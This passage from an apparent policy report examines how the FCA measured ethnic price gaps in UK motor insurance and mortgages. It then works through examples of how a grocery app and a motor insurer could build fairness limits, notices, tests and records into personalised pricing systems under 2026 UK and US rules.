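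The records also under-represent people from minority ethnic backgrounds, who make up 18.3 per cent of the population in the census figures but an estimated 12.4 per cent of the customers in the cleaned data. Part of the gap probably arises because fewer of them own cars, and part may arise because the FCA left out cancelled policies. In a poll that Hann and colleagues report, people of colour were three times as likely as white people to have cancelled their car insurance in the previous year. If they cancelled because of high premiums, the FCA excluded some of the people worst affected.

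Pooling insurers' data can hide a problem at one of them. If ten insurers of equal size had an average unexplained gap of £28, each might have a gap of £28, or nine might have none and the tenth £280. The FCA's model gave each insurer its own price level but estimated a single effect of minority share for all of them. The measured precision of that estimate changed somewhat when the economists allowed for prices being related within a firm, which they suggested could be due to firms' different business models and local presence. With several hundred thousand records per insurer on average, the FCA could run the regression separately for each one, which would be more useful to its supervisors than a market average.

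The FCA's other statistical checks give only limited reassurance. It repeatedly fitted the model to part of the data and tested it on the rest. The results were similar each time, which shows that the pattern is stable but doesn't identify its cause. The FCA also used a Hausman test to check whether unmeasured differences between neighbourhoods were distorting the results, and found no evidence that they were. But the test could not include minority share, because each neighbourhood has only one value for it. It therefore could not show whether an unmeasured factor, such as higher local repair costs, tends to occur where more minority residents live.

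The £28 may have an innocent explanation if repairs cost more in those neighbourhoods and the forecasts missed it, but not if insurers charge higher margins there because people are less likely to switch. The economists call their study descriptive rather than causal, and they had no data on profit margins. They also looked only at the core premium, excluding add-ons, so a group could pay similar premiums but more overall.

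### Replies to the findings

In *Motor insurance pricing and local area ethnicity*, Graeme Reynolds, the FCA's director of competition and interim director of insurance, writes that "we don't – and probably can't – know" why the unexplained gap exists. Possible explanations include motoring convictions that an insurer leaves out of expected claims cost, how it divides up its fixed costs, and extra charges where it has too little data to be sure of the risk. Reynolds also mentions "behavioural factors". If these include a customer's reluctance to shop around, that part of the gap is margin and is unrelated to risk.

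No model will ever account for every pound, but it seems too pessimistic to say that a regulator can't find out whether the last £28 was cost or profit. The FCA could ask insurers to price the same customer at different postcodes and to split each quote into expected claims, expenses and margin. The split would show which it was, though not why claims differ between areas.

Reynolds concludes that the way to lower premiums in these areas is to reduce the cost of claims, which needs action from government and industry as well as the FCA. This conclusion follows if the forecasts are fair. It also means the FCA has not asked insurers to address the part of the gap it could not explain.

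Citizens Advice has largely accepted the FCA's result, writing to the House of Commons Treasury Committee in July 2026 that the differences were "largely explained by pricing of risk". Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Citizens Advice on consumer finance follow-up* (2026), which summarises the letter, quotes the charity as disappointed that "no action followed" to help people facing higher costs. The charity had proposed vouchers to help low-income households pay for car insurance, but neither the government's taskforce nor its financial inclusion committee took up the idea.

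This is a considerable change from 2022, when the charity wanted the FCA to make insurers account for ethnic differences in their prices. Vouchers would help people who can't afford a premium even if it accurately reflects their risk, and taxpayers or other customers would presumably have to fund the vouchers. The argument has moved from whether insurers are discriminating to who should pay for high risk.

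Insurers' public position has hardly changed. According to The Independent, the Association of British Insurers repeated that ethnicity plays no part in premiums but could not explain the disparity. The FCA's study gives insurers a much better answer, at least for the market as a whole, but an individual insurer would still need to show that the result holds for its own customers.

Barrow Cadbury Trust's *Driving Change Policy Ideas to Tackle the Car Insurance Poverty Premium* (2025), published five months before the FCA's study, covers groups the FCA did not examine. It reports research which found that disabled people and lone parents were also more likely to face higher premiums or be unable to afford a car, and that people with more than one protected characteristic were at even greater risk. A study that examines one characteristic at a time could miss this, because an insurer's price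 gap might be small for disabled customers and for minority ethnic customers but large for customers who are both.

In a letter to the same committee, Which? calls instead for legal limits on the use of factors unrelated to risk, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Which? on consumer finance oral evidence follow-up* (2026). In the two-area example, such a law could remove no more than the £10 or £60 that expected claims and expenses do not explain. The other £200 or more would remain, because it comes from the forecasts. Such a limit would help customers whose insurers charge them a high margin more than it would help people who live in areas where insurance is expensive.

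### The FCA's mortgage study

Earlier in 2025 the FCA had carried out a similar study of mortgages, but with data on individuals. *An empirical analysis of pricing differences by demographic characteristics in the UK mortgage market* (Bogiatzis-Gibbons, Charles and colleagues, 2025) used dates of birth and postcodes to match people in the Financial Lives survey to records of new mortgages. The matched data covered 12,296 mortgages and included the borrowers' sex, age, ethnicity, sexual orientation and health.

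The raw gaps were small. Borrowers from minority ethnic groups paid interest rates 0.01 percentage points lower than others. Borrowers with a health condition paid 0.10 points more, or about £200 a year on a £200,000 loan. Those with a health condition also tended to pay lower upfront fees, so some may have been spreading the cost over time.

The economists then trained a machine learning model to predict each mortgage's interest rate from the type of product, the size of the loan relative to the property's value, the fees, the lender and many other facts, including the borrower's personal characteristics. Those characteristics had little or no effect on the prediction. Health had the largest effect among them, changing the predicted rate by about 0.014 percentage points, or £28 a year on a £200,000 loan.

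This makes sense because British lenders usually publish a range of mortgages and offer each one at the same rate to everyone who qualifies. That leaves little room to personalise the price of a given mortgage, so a disadvantaged group is more likely to end up with worse mortgages than to pay more for the same one. Suppose a lender offers one mortgage at 4 per cent and another at 5 per cent. If 80 per cent of one group gets the cheaper mortgage but only 40 per cent of another does, the first group pays 4.2 per cent on average and the second 4.6 per cent. The gap disappears when an analyst compares people with the same mortgage.

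Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues distinguish "pricing fairness", where groups pay nearly the same price, from "demand fairness", where they have similar access to products. They found no evidence of a problem with pricing fairness, but could not rule out unequal access because they had no data on the mortgages people had failed to get. The motor study shares this weakness. It compared customers of the same insurer with the same type of policy, so it could miss a group that pays more because the cheapest insurers rarely quote for its members.

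The mortgage study also lacked credit scores, which lenders may use to set prices or decide who qualifies. Its sample included only 85 Black borrowers, too few to say much about whether their rates differed. Some of the model's inputs, such as region, may also be linked to ethnicity, so the model could attribute to region a difference that falls mainly on one ethnic group. The study's great advantage is that it did not rely on guesses about ethnicity based on where people lived, but this meant using a sample about 500 times smaller than the one for motor insurance.

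### Prices with no risk in them

Shops usually have no forecast of claims or defaults to explain why their prices differ between groups. A carton of milk costs a grocer about the same whoever buys it, so the raw price gap between groups is close to the gap in margins. An analyst therefore needs far less data to measure the margin gap than in insurance or lending.

Take the grocer that charges £4.40 for milk to households with several children and £4.00 to everyone else. Suppose 40 per cent of its minority ethnic customers live in such households, compared with 15 per cent of its white customers. If everyone buys the same amount, minority ethnic customers pay an average of £4.16 and white customers £4.06. If the milk costs £3.20 to supply in every case, adjusting for cost removes none of the 10p gap, and the grocer makes an average of 10p more profit per sale from minority ethnic customers.

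A retailer may still have real differences in cost, such as higher rents or longer delivery routes in some areas. If it cost the grocer 10p a carton more to serve large families, that would account for 2.5p of the 10p gap, because the proportion of customers in large families differs by 25 percentage points. The grocer would have to justify the other 7.5p some other way, and could not point to differences in risk, as an insurer might.

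An analyst also has to compare the right prices. Uber and Lyft say they use personal data for promotions but not for base fares, so a comparison of base fares could find no gap even if one group received far fewer discounts. The analyst would have to compare what customers finally paid for similar rides, including customers who received no offer. If high prices drive a group away, those people will be missing from the sales records, so a careful check would also compare the prices the company quoted.

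## How a company can build these duties into a pricing system

A company that personalises prices has to turn its legal duties into decisions about software, such as which data the system may use and what it should maximise. This section uses two invented companies as examples. One is an American grocery delivery app that operates in several states, including New York and Maryland, and wants to offer personal discounts. The other is a British motor insurer that sells by phone and through comparison websites. Both choose cautious designs, and other designs could also be lawful.

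### Choosing the data

A company can start by listing the data its pricing software may use and blocking everything else. A list of forbidden data would be riskier, because it would let in anything nobody had thought to forbid, such as a phone's battery level. For each permitted item, the company can record where the data came from, what it told customers when it collected the data, and who approved the use.

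Regular orders of nappies, halal meat or gluten-free bread reveal something about a customer's children, religion or health, so past orders aren't necessarily safe to use, even though customers know the app has them. The app therefore gives its pricing model only three figures: how many orders a customer placed in the last 90 days, how much they usually spend, and how long ago they last ordered. It buys no data from brokers, because it would have to check what people had agreed to. These limits will make the forecasts less accurate, but that probably matters little for a system that only offers modest discounts.

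The insurer needs separate lists of permitted inputs for its claims model and its margin model, because a fact that is acceptable for forecasting claims may be hard to defend as a basis for setting the margin. The claims model may use age, postcode and driving record if the insurer has evidence that they predict claims. The margin model may use only the sales channel and the type of cover. The insurer also keeps the claims forecast out of the margin model, because a forecast built from age and postcode carries information about both.

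### Choosing what to maximise

If the company sets the app's software to maximise profit, the software will learn to withhold discounts from people who would order anyway. Changing the goal to winning extra orders would have much the same effect. Suppose a $5 discount raises the chance of an order this week from 90 to 92 per cent for a regular customer, and from 10 to 20 per cent for a lapsed one. Giving 1,000 discounts to regulars would bring in 20 extra orders, while giving them to lapsed customers would bring in 100, so the software would still favour lapsed customers. The company keeps profit as the goal, uses limits to restrain the software, and tells customers what the software is estimating.

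The insurer's pricing model could rely on breaking the renewal rule without anyone intending it. If the model assumes that the margin on new customers will rise each year, it will set low prices for their first policies based on later income that the insurer cannot lawfully collect. The insurer therefore sets the model to assume that the margin on a customer will be the same at renewal.

The new-customer price is also the ceiling for renewals, which creates a subtler problem. Suppose a brand has 10,000 customers due to renew and attracts only 500 new ones a year. Raising the new-customer price by £20 might drive away 100 new customers worth £50 each, a loss of £5,000. But the insurer could then charge renewing customers up to £20 more, which is worth up to £200,000 if they all stay. Software that maximised the brand's total profit could therefore produce a form of brand cycling without anyone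 intending it. To prevent this, the insurer sets new-customer prices with a model that counts only the profit on new sales.

### Limits outside the model

Both companies put their firmest limits in a separate program, so retraining the model can't remove them. The program checks each price after the model calculates it and before a customer sees it.

The app's program rejects any price above the list price and any discount over 10 per cent. Customers whose data is missing pay the list price. The program switches off personal discounts for delivery addresses in Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey, unless the app's lawyers confirm that the state's ban allows them. According to *FTC oversight hearing*, more than 60 state bills on personalised pricing were pending in April 2026, so the app keeps its state rules in a table that lawyers can edit without changing the model. It also doesn't use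 personal data to set delivery fees, because the FTC was working on a possible rule about fees for online delivery and groceries.

The app could get round its ban on charging more than the list price by raising the list price. If milk would cost $4.10 at a single price, the app could list it at $4.40 and give three-quarters of customers 40 cents off. The average price would still be $4.10, but the other customers would pay 30 cents more. The app therefore sets its list prices first, using a model that doesn't take personal discounts into account.

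The insurer's program stops any renewal letter that quotes more than the customer would pay as a new customer, and caps the margin at £70. Suppose a policy costs £400 in claims and expenses, and the insurer estimates e, the measure of price sensitivity, at 9 for customers from comparison websites and 5 for those who phone. The pricing formula gives premiums of £450 for the website customers and £500 for the phone customers. The cap reduces the phone customers' premium to £470, which makes it easier for the insurer to show that people who are uncomfortable buying online still get fair value.

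### When a fairness limit backfires

A company could also limit the difference between two groups' prices, but it first has to decide what it wants to equalise. In *Price Discrimination with Fairness Constraints*, Maxime Cohen, Adam Elmachtoub and Xiao Lei (2022) offer four definitions of fairness. Price fairness means that the groups pay the same price, and demand fairness means that the same proportion of each group buys. Surplus fairness equalises the gap between the price and the most that customers would have paid, while no-purchase fairness equalises what the product was worth to the people who did not buy it. A seller generally cannot satisfy all four at once. *Balancing Profit and Fairness in Risk-Based Pricing Markets* (2025) cites this result and chooses demand fairness for its own model because that definition directly measures whether a group is taking part in a market, which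 matters in credit, education and healthcare.

Suppose a product costs $20 to supply. At a price of p dollars, one group buys 100 − p units and a keener group buys 140 − p. Profit from the first group is (p − 20)(100 − p), which is highest at $60, halfway between 20 and 100. The same reasoning gives $80 for the keener group. At these two prices, total profit is 40 × 40 + 60 × 60 = $5,200.

Now cap the gap between the two prices at $10. If the first group pays p and the second p + 10, profit is

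(p − 20)(100 − p) + (p − 10)(130 − p).

The first part is highest at p = 60 and the second at p = 70. Both fall at the same rate on either side of their peaks, so their sum is highest at $65, which makes the second group's price $75. If the company must charge everyone the same price, profit is (p − 20)(240 − 2p), which is highest at $70.

| Rule | First group pays | Second group pays | Profit | First group's surplus | Second group's surplus |
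|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | $60 | $80 | $5,200 | $800 | $1,800 |
| Gap of at most $10 | $65 | $75 | $5,150 | $612.50 | $2,112.50 |
| One price | $70 | $70 | $5,000 | $450 | $2,450 |
| No price above $75 | $60 | $75 | $5,175 | $800 | $2,112.50 |

The first group pays more under either limit on the price gap. Its surplus, the difference between the most its members would have paid and what they did pay, falls by almost half when prices are equal. If this group is poorer, or is the one discrimination law is meant to protect, the company has made its prices more equal at that group's expense.

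Equal prices can even shut a group out. If the second group's demand were 240 − p, the most profitable price for it would be $130. With a single price low enough for both groups to buy, the company would earn at most $11,250, by charging $95. It would earn $12,100 by selling only to the second group at $130, so it would choose that price. The first group would then buy nothing, and the second would pay the same as before.

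A ceiling avoids this problem in the example. If the company may not charge anyone more than $75, the second group pays the same as under the $10 cap on the gap, and the company has no reason to raise the first group's price. The company also earns $25 more than under that cap. The insurer's £70 limit on margins is a ceiling of this kind. But a ceiling leaves a larger gap between the groups, and the company may still have to justify that gap under the Equality Act if the members of one group share a protected characteristic. In a competitive market, the company may also have to recover the lost margin from other customers.

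Demand fairness, which requires the same proportion of each group to buy, would instead widen the price gap in this example beyond what the company would choose freely. If the groups contain 100 and 140 people who each buy at most one unit, 40 per cent of the first group and 43 per cent of the second buy without a limit. At a single price, the proportions are 30 and 50 per cent. To make them equal, the company would have to charge the second group 1.4 times as much as the first, and its most profitable prices would be about $58 and $81.

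### Learning prices under a limit

These calculations assume that the company knows how customers respond to prices. In practice, it learns this by trying different prices, and it has to stay within its limits while doing so.

*Fairness-aware Online Price Discrimination with Nonparametric Demand Models* (2021) studies a seller that learns the demand of two groups while keeping the gap between their prices within a limit in every period. The limit is a fraction of the gap the seller would choose without it, so the seller has to estimate the limit as well as the demand. An auditor could check a fixed limit, such as $10, from a list of quotes, but would have to examine the demand model to check a limit of half the unrestricted gap.

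"Regret" is the profit a seller loses while learning about demand, compared with a seller that knew it from the start. *Fairness-aware Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Strategic Buyers* (2025) sets out a method for sellers whose customers may disguise which group they belong to in order to get a lower price. If customers can learn how fair the prices are, the method's regret grows with the square root of time, and the paper proves that no method can improve on that rate. A system can still learn under a fairness limit, since over a period 100 times as long, its total loss is about 10 times as large and its average loss per sale falls by about nine-tenths.

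Part of the cost is unavoidable because a seller may learn nothing about demand by charging the most profitable price. Suppose the seller in the example does not know whether the first group's demand is 100 − p or 160 − 2p. At $60 it sells 40 units under either formula, so it could charge that price for years without finding out. If the second formula is right, it should charge $50 and earn $1,800 instead of $1,600. A trial at $55 would show which formula is right, because the seller would sell 45 units under the first and 50 under the second. But if the gap between the two groups' prices is already at its maximum, the seller would have to lower the second group's price too, which makes the trial more expensive.

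### Keeping the notice true

The app shows this notice beside a discounted price:

> We took 40 cents off this price for you. We use your past orders through this account to estimate whether you would buy without a discount.

In New York, the app adds the sentence the state requires. Customers who get no discount also need a notice, because the software has used their data to predict that they will probably buy at full price. The app tells them that other customers may see a lower price, and why.

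A notice can become false when the model changes, for example if an engineer adds the customer's neighbourhood as an input and nobody tells the team that writes the notices. It can also mislead customers by listing data that the model no longer uses. A company can prevent both problems by storing the notice with the model's list of inputs and blocking the release of a new version if the two disagree. A notice saying only that the company "may use information about you" would not need these updates, but it would tell customers almost nothing.

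The law firm Kennedys, in *Deploying AI in financial services in the UK*, advises companies to make sure their privacy information matches what they can show the system does. The insurer applies the same principle to its call centre. Suppose a customer's premium rises by £30, from £420 to £450, with £10 of the rise due to higher expected claims and £20 to a higher margin. An adviser who blamed the whole rise on claims would give a false explanation, so the insurer's system shows advisers how much each part of the premium has changed.

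### Testing before launch

Both companies first decide how large a price gap between groups would delay the launch. They then run last month's customers through the new system, without charging anyone the resulting prices, and compare prices across groups using the tests described earlier. A team that sets the threshold after seeing the results may be tempted to choose one that the system passes.

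They also test the limits with cases that should be blocked. The insurer enters a renewal price £1 above the maximum into its checking program, and the app company enters a discounted order from Maryland into its own. If either gets through, the company has found an error before it affects a customer.

The insurer must also carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis required before a company uses personal data in a way likely to pose a high risk to people's rights. WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026) advises firms that use AI in pricing to test its outputs for fairness, suitability and foreseeable harm, and to document the results. The insurer could also apply to the FCA's AI Live Testing programme, which FOW (2026), a financial trade publication, describes as a way to try systems in real conditions with the regulator's support and oversight.

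### Price tests on live customers

In New York, an app that runs a random price test may have to display the state's notice if it uses account numbers to assign customers to test groups. The company can instead charge every customer of one store the same price for a week and change the price the next week, so neighbours who compare phones will see the same price. But a test on 40 stores gives much less precise results than one on 100,000 customers, because anything that affects a whole store, such as a rival's sale, can distort the results.

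If the insurer tests prices by randomly quoting identical new customers £441 or £459 for car insurance, it is unclear which figure an existing customer would pay as a new one, and so which figure limits the renewal price. The insurer uses the lower figure. This makes the test more expensive, but no renewing customer can then complain that they would have paid less as a new one.

Both companies also check who ended up in each test group. Random assignment produces similar groups in a large test, but in a small one it can easily give most of the disabled customers the higher price.

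### When the model retrains itself

Models that keep learning from new data after launch can adapt faster to changes in customers' behaviour but are harder to test and audit, according to *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026). Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director, led the review for the regulator's board to examine how AI could change retail finance. The insurer doesn't let its pricing models learn continuously. It retrains them once a month, and each new version has to pass the same tests as the first before it replaces the old one.

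The tests have to cover groups of customers as well as the overall average. Suppose an update leaves the average premium at £450 but adds £18 for customers over 70, who make up a tenth of the total, and takes £2 off for everyone else. A manager who checked only the average would miss both changes. The insurer therefore compares old and new prices for the same set of customers, divided by age, sales channel and area, and a person has to approve any change of more than 1 per cent for a group.

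An unchanged model can also become less accurate as conditions change. If repair costs rise fastest for electric cars, last year's forecast will underestimate their owners' claims, so the insurer compares forecasts with actual claims every month. A smaller firm could monitor less. The FCA reviewed firms' monitoring of customer outcomes in July 2026, and Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA good and poor practice examples in relation to monitoring consumer outcomes* (2026) reports that the FCA will accept a focused set of indicators from small firms that can show how they find and deal with harm.

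### Software from a supplier

Many companies buy their pricing software. The supplier then knows how the model works and the buyer knows who the customers are, so neither may be able to explain a price without the other. According to MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026), the FCA learned from about 140 financial firms in 2025 that they found it difficult to judge whether suppliers' use of AI fitted their own risk policies. O'Hanlon's *FCA guidance warns about ‘overreliance’ on AI providers* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the FCA warned of "overreliance" on AI providers.

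The insurer's contract covers most of this by requiring the supplier to list every input, give notice before changing the model, let the insurer keep the old version while it tests the new one, and hand over the records behind any quote. The insurer itself runs the program that enforces its limits, so a faulty update from the supplier can't make it send out an unlawful renewal price.

If a supplier refuses to reveal how its model works, the buyer can still test it by comparing its prices for pairs of invented customers who differ in only one respect, such as surname or email provider. This can catch a problem caused by a single fact but will miss one that appears only when several facts combine. If a small company lacks the bargaining power to get better terms, a simpler product that it can inspect may be safer to buy.

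### What to record

For every quote, the app stores the time to the second, the list price, the discount, the data used, the version of the model and the notice the customer saw. The time matters because Uber and Consumer Reports disagreed about whether fares had changed within a minute. The app keeps quotes customers turned down as well as those they accepted.

The insurer also splits each premium into expected claims, expenses and margin, and stores the price the same person would have paid as a new customer. Mills argues that a regulated firm may need to show why it treated one customer differently from another, and that its answer is inadequate if nobody can reconstruct the reasons for it.

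These records also create risks, because they contain personal data that the company has to protect and eventually delete, and the FTC or FCA can demand them as evidence. But the FCA expects firms to show that customers are getting good outcomes, and an insurer with no records would struggle to do that even if its prices were fair. The app has more of a choice about what to keep under Section 5, because the FTC has to prove its case, but without records the app would find it hard to rebut a misleading set of screenshots.

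### Who answers for a failure

The company that runs the app remains legally responsible for its prices even if it buys the pricing software from a supplier. If the supplier makes a mistake, the FTC can still pursue the company, which may then try to recover its costs under the contract. The FTC can also name individual executives who took part in a deceptive practice or had the authority to control it. The company has no legal duty to choose a responsible person in advance, but it does so because otherwise its engineers, lawyers and marketing staff could each assume that somebody else was checking the notices.

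The insurer has less freedom because the UK's Senior Managers Regime requires financial firms to set out in writing what each top manager is responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule, the FCA can fine or ban the manager in charge of that area, provided it shows that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Pinsent Masons' *No bespoke rules for AI, FCA re-emphasises* quotes the FCA as saying that, at firms under the "enhanced" version of the regime, this responsibility covers "any use of AI" in a manager's area.

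If a faulty update makes the insurer overcharge 2,000 renewing customers by £15 each, it must repay the £30,000 whether or not anyone was careless. The manager in charge of pricing probably won't be held personally responsible if she ordered the tests, read the monthly reports and stopped the letters as soon as the error appeared, but she is much more likely to be if she ignored three warnings from the system.

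She can't personally approve 50,000 quotes a day, so reasonable steps must mean approving the limits, the tests and each new version of the model. Adding a person to check individual prices may achieve little. Mills warns that human oversight weakens when reviewers have too much to do, lack the right information or trust the model too readily.

It remains unclear which steps count as reasonable when a firm uses AI. *From assistant to decision-maker* (Freshfields, 2026) notes that firms asked the Mills Review for clearer guidance on this, and that the House of Commons Treasury Committee had asked the FCA to provide it by the end of 2026. The FCA published guidance in October, but Rundle complains that it does little to clarify what the regulator expects (*BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, 2026). Until the FCA brings a case, a manager's best protection is probably a dated record of what she checked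 and why she thought it sufficient.

### The FCA's position on AI in 2026

The FCA does not plan rules specifically for AI. It applies its existing rules, including the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime, to whatever technology a firm uses. The Mills Review, which the FCA published in July 2026, did not recommend AI-specific regulation either. When it was published, the FCA's chair, Ashley Alder, called the regulator's reliance on the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime "critical" to keeping pace with change.

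Mills warned that AI could enable opaque or individualised prices and exploit people's vulnerabilities. According to Freshfields, his review also found that AI may make it harder to tell when customers are paying more without getting anything extra, which is what a fair value assessment is supposed to reveal. One of the review's seven recommendations is that the FCA monitor the move to more autonomous models and adapt its framework as needed, so existing rules may change.

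The October guidance collects examples of good and poor practice, which the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) draws from the regulator's supervision, discussions with firms and testing programmes. The examples cover the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, according to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), which reproduces an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins. Latham & Watkins expects supervisors to examine firms' use of AI more closely and advises firms to compare each of their systems with the examples.

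There is a good case for avoiding AI-specific pricing rules. An insurer can overcharge loyal customers with a spreadsheet as easily as with a neural network, and the renewal rule covers both. A rule that applied only to AI would also lead to disputes over which formulas count as AI. But without AI-specific rules, firms have to work out for themselves how broad duties apply to unfamiliar systems, which LawFuel reports they have found difficult. A large insurer can pay lawyers and statisticians to do this, but a small one may instead avoid lawful, useful methods.

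The FCA's next concern is AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. In November it published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (FCA, 2026), which sets out its expectations of financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. It wants firms to communicate transparently with customers, according to *FCA emphasises ‘consumer transparency’ in AI expectations* (O'Hanlon, 2026).

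The Mills Review suggests that if enough people used AI agents, the agents' constant search for better deals could in theory alter prices in markets such as savings and insurance. In a survey for the review, a fifth of consumers said they would be likely to use AI that acts by itself within goals they set. An insurer would find it hard to earn a high margin from a customer whose agent compared every renewal quote with the rest of the market. But its software might identify customers without an agent as less likely to leave, and charge them more from the outset. The renewal rule would not prevent that, so the insurer's cap on margins would matter most for customers who still shop for themselves.
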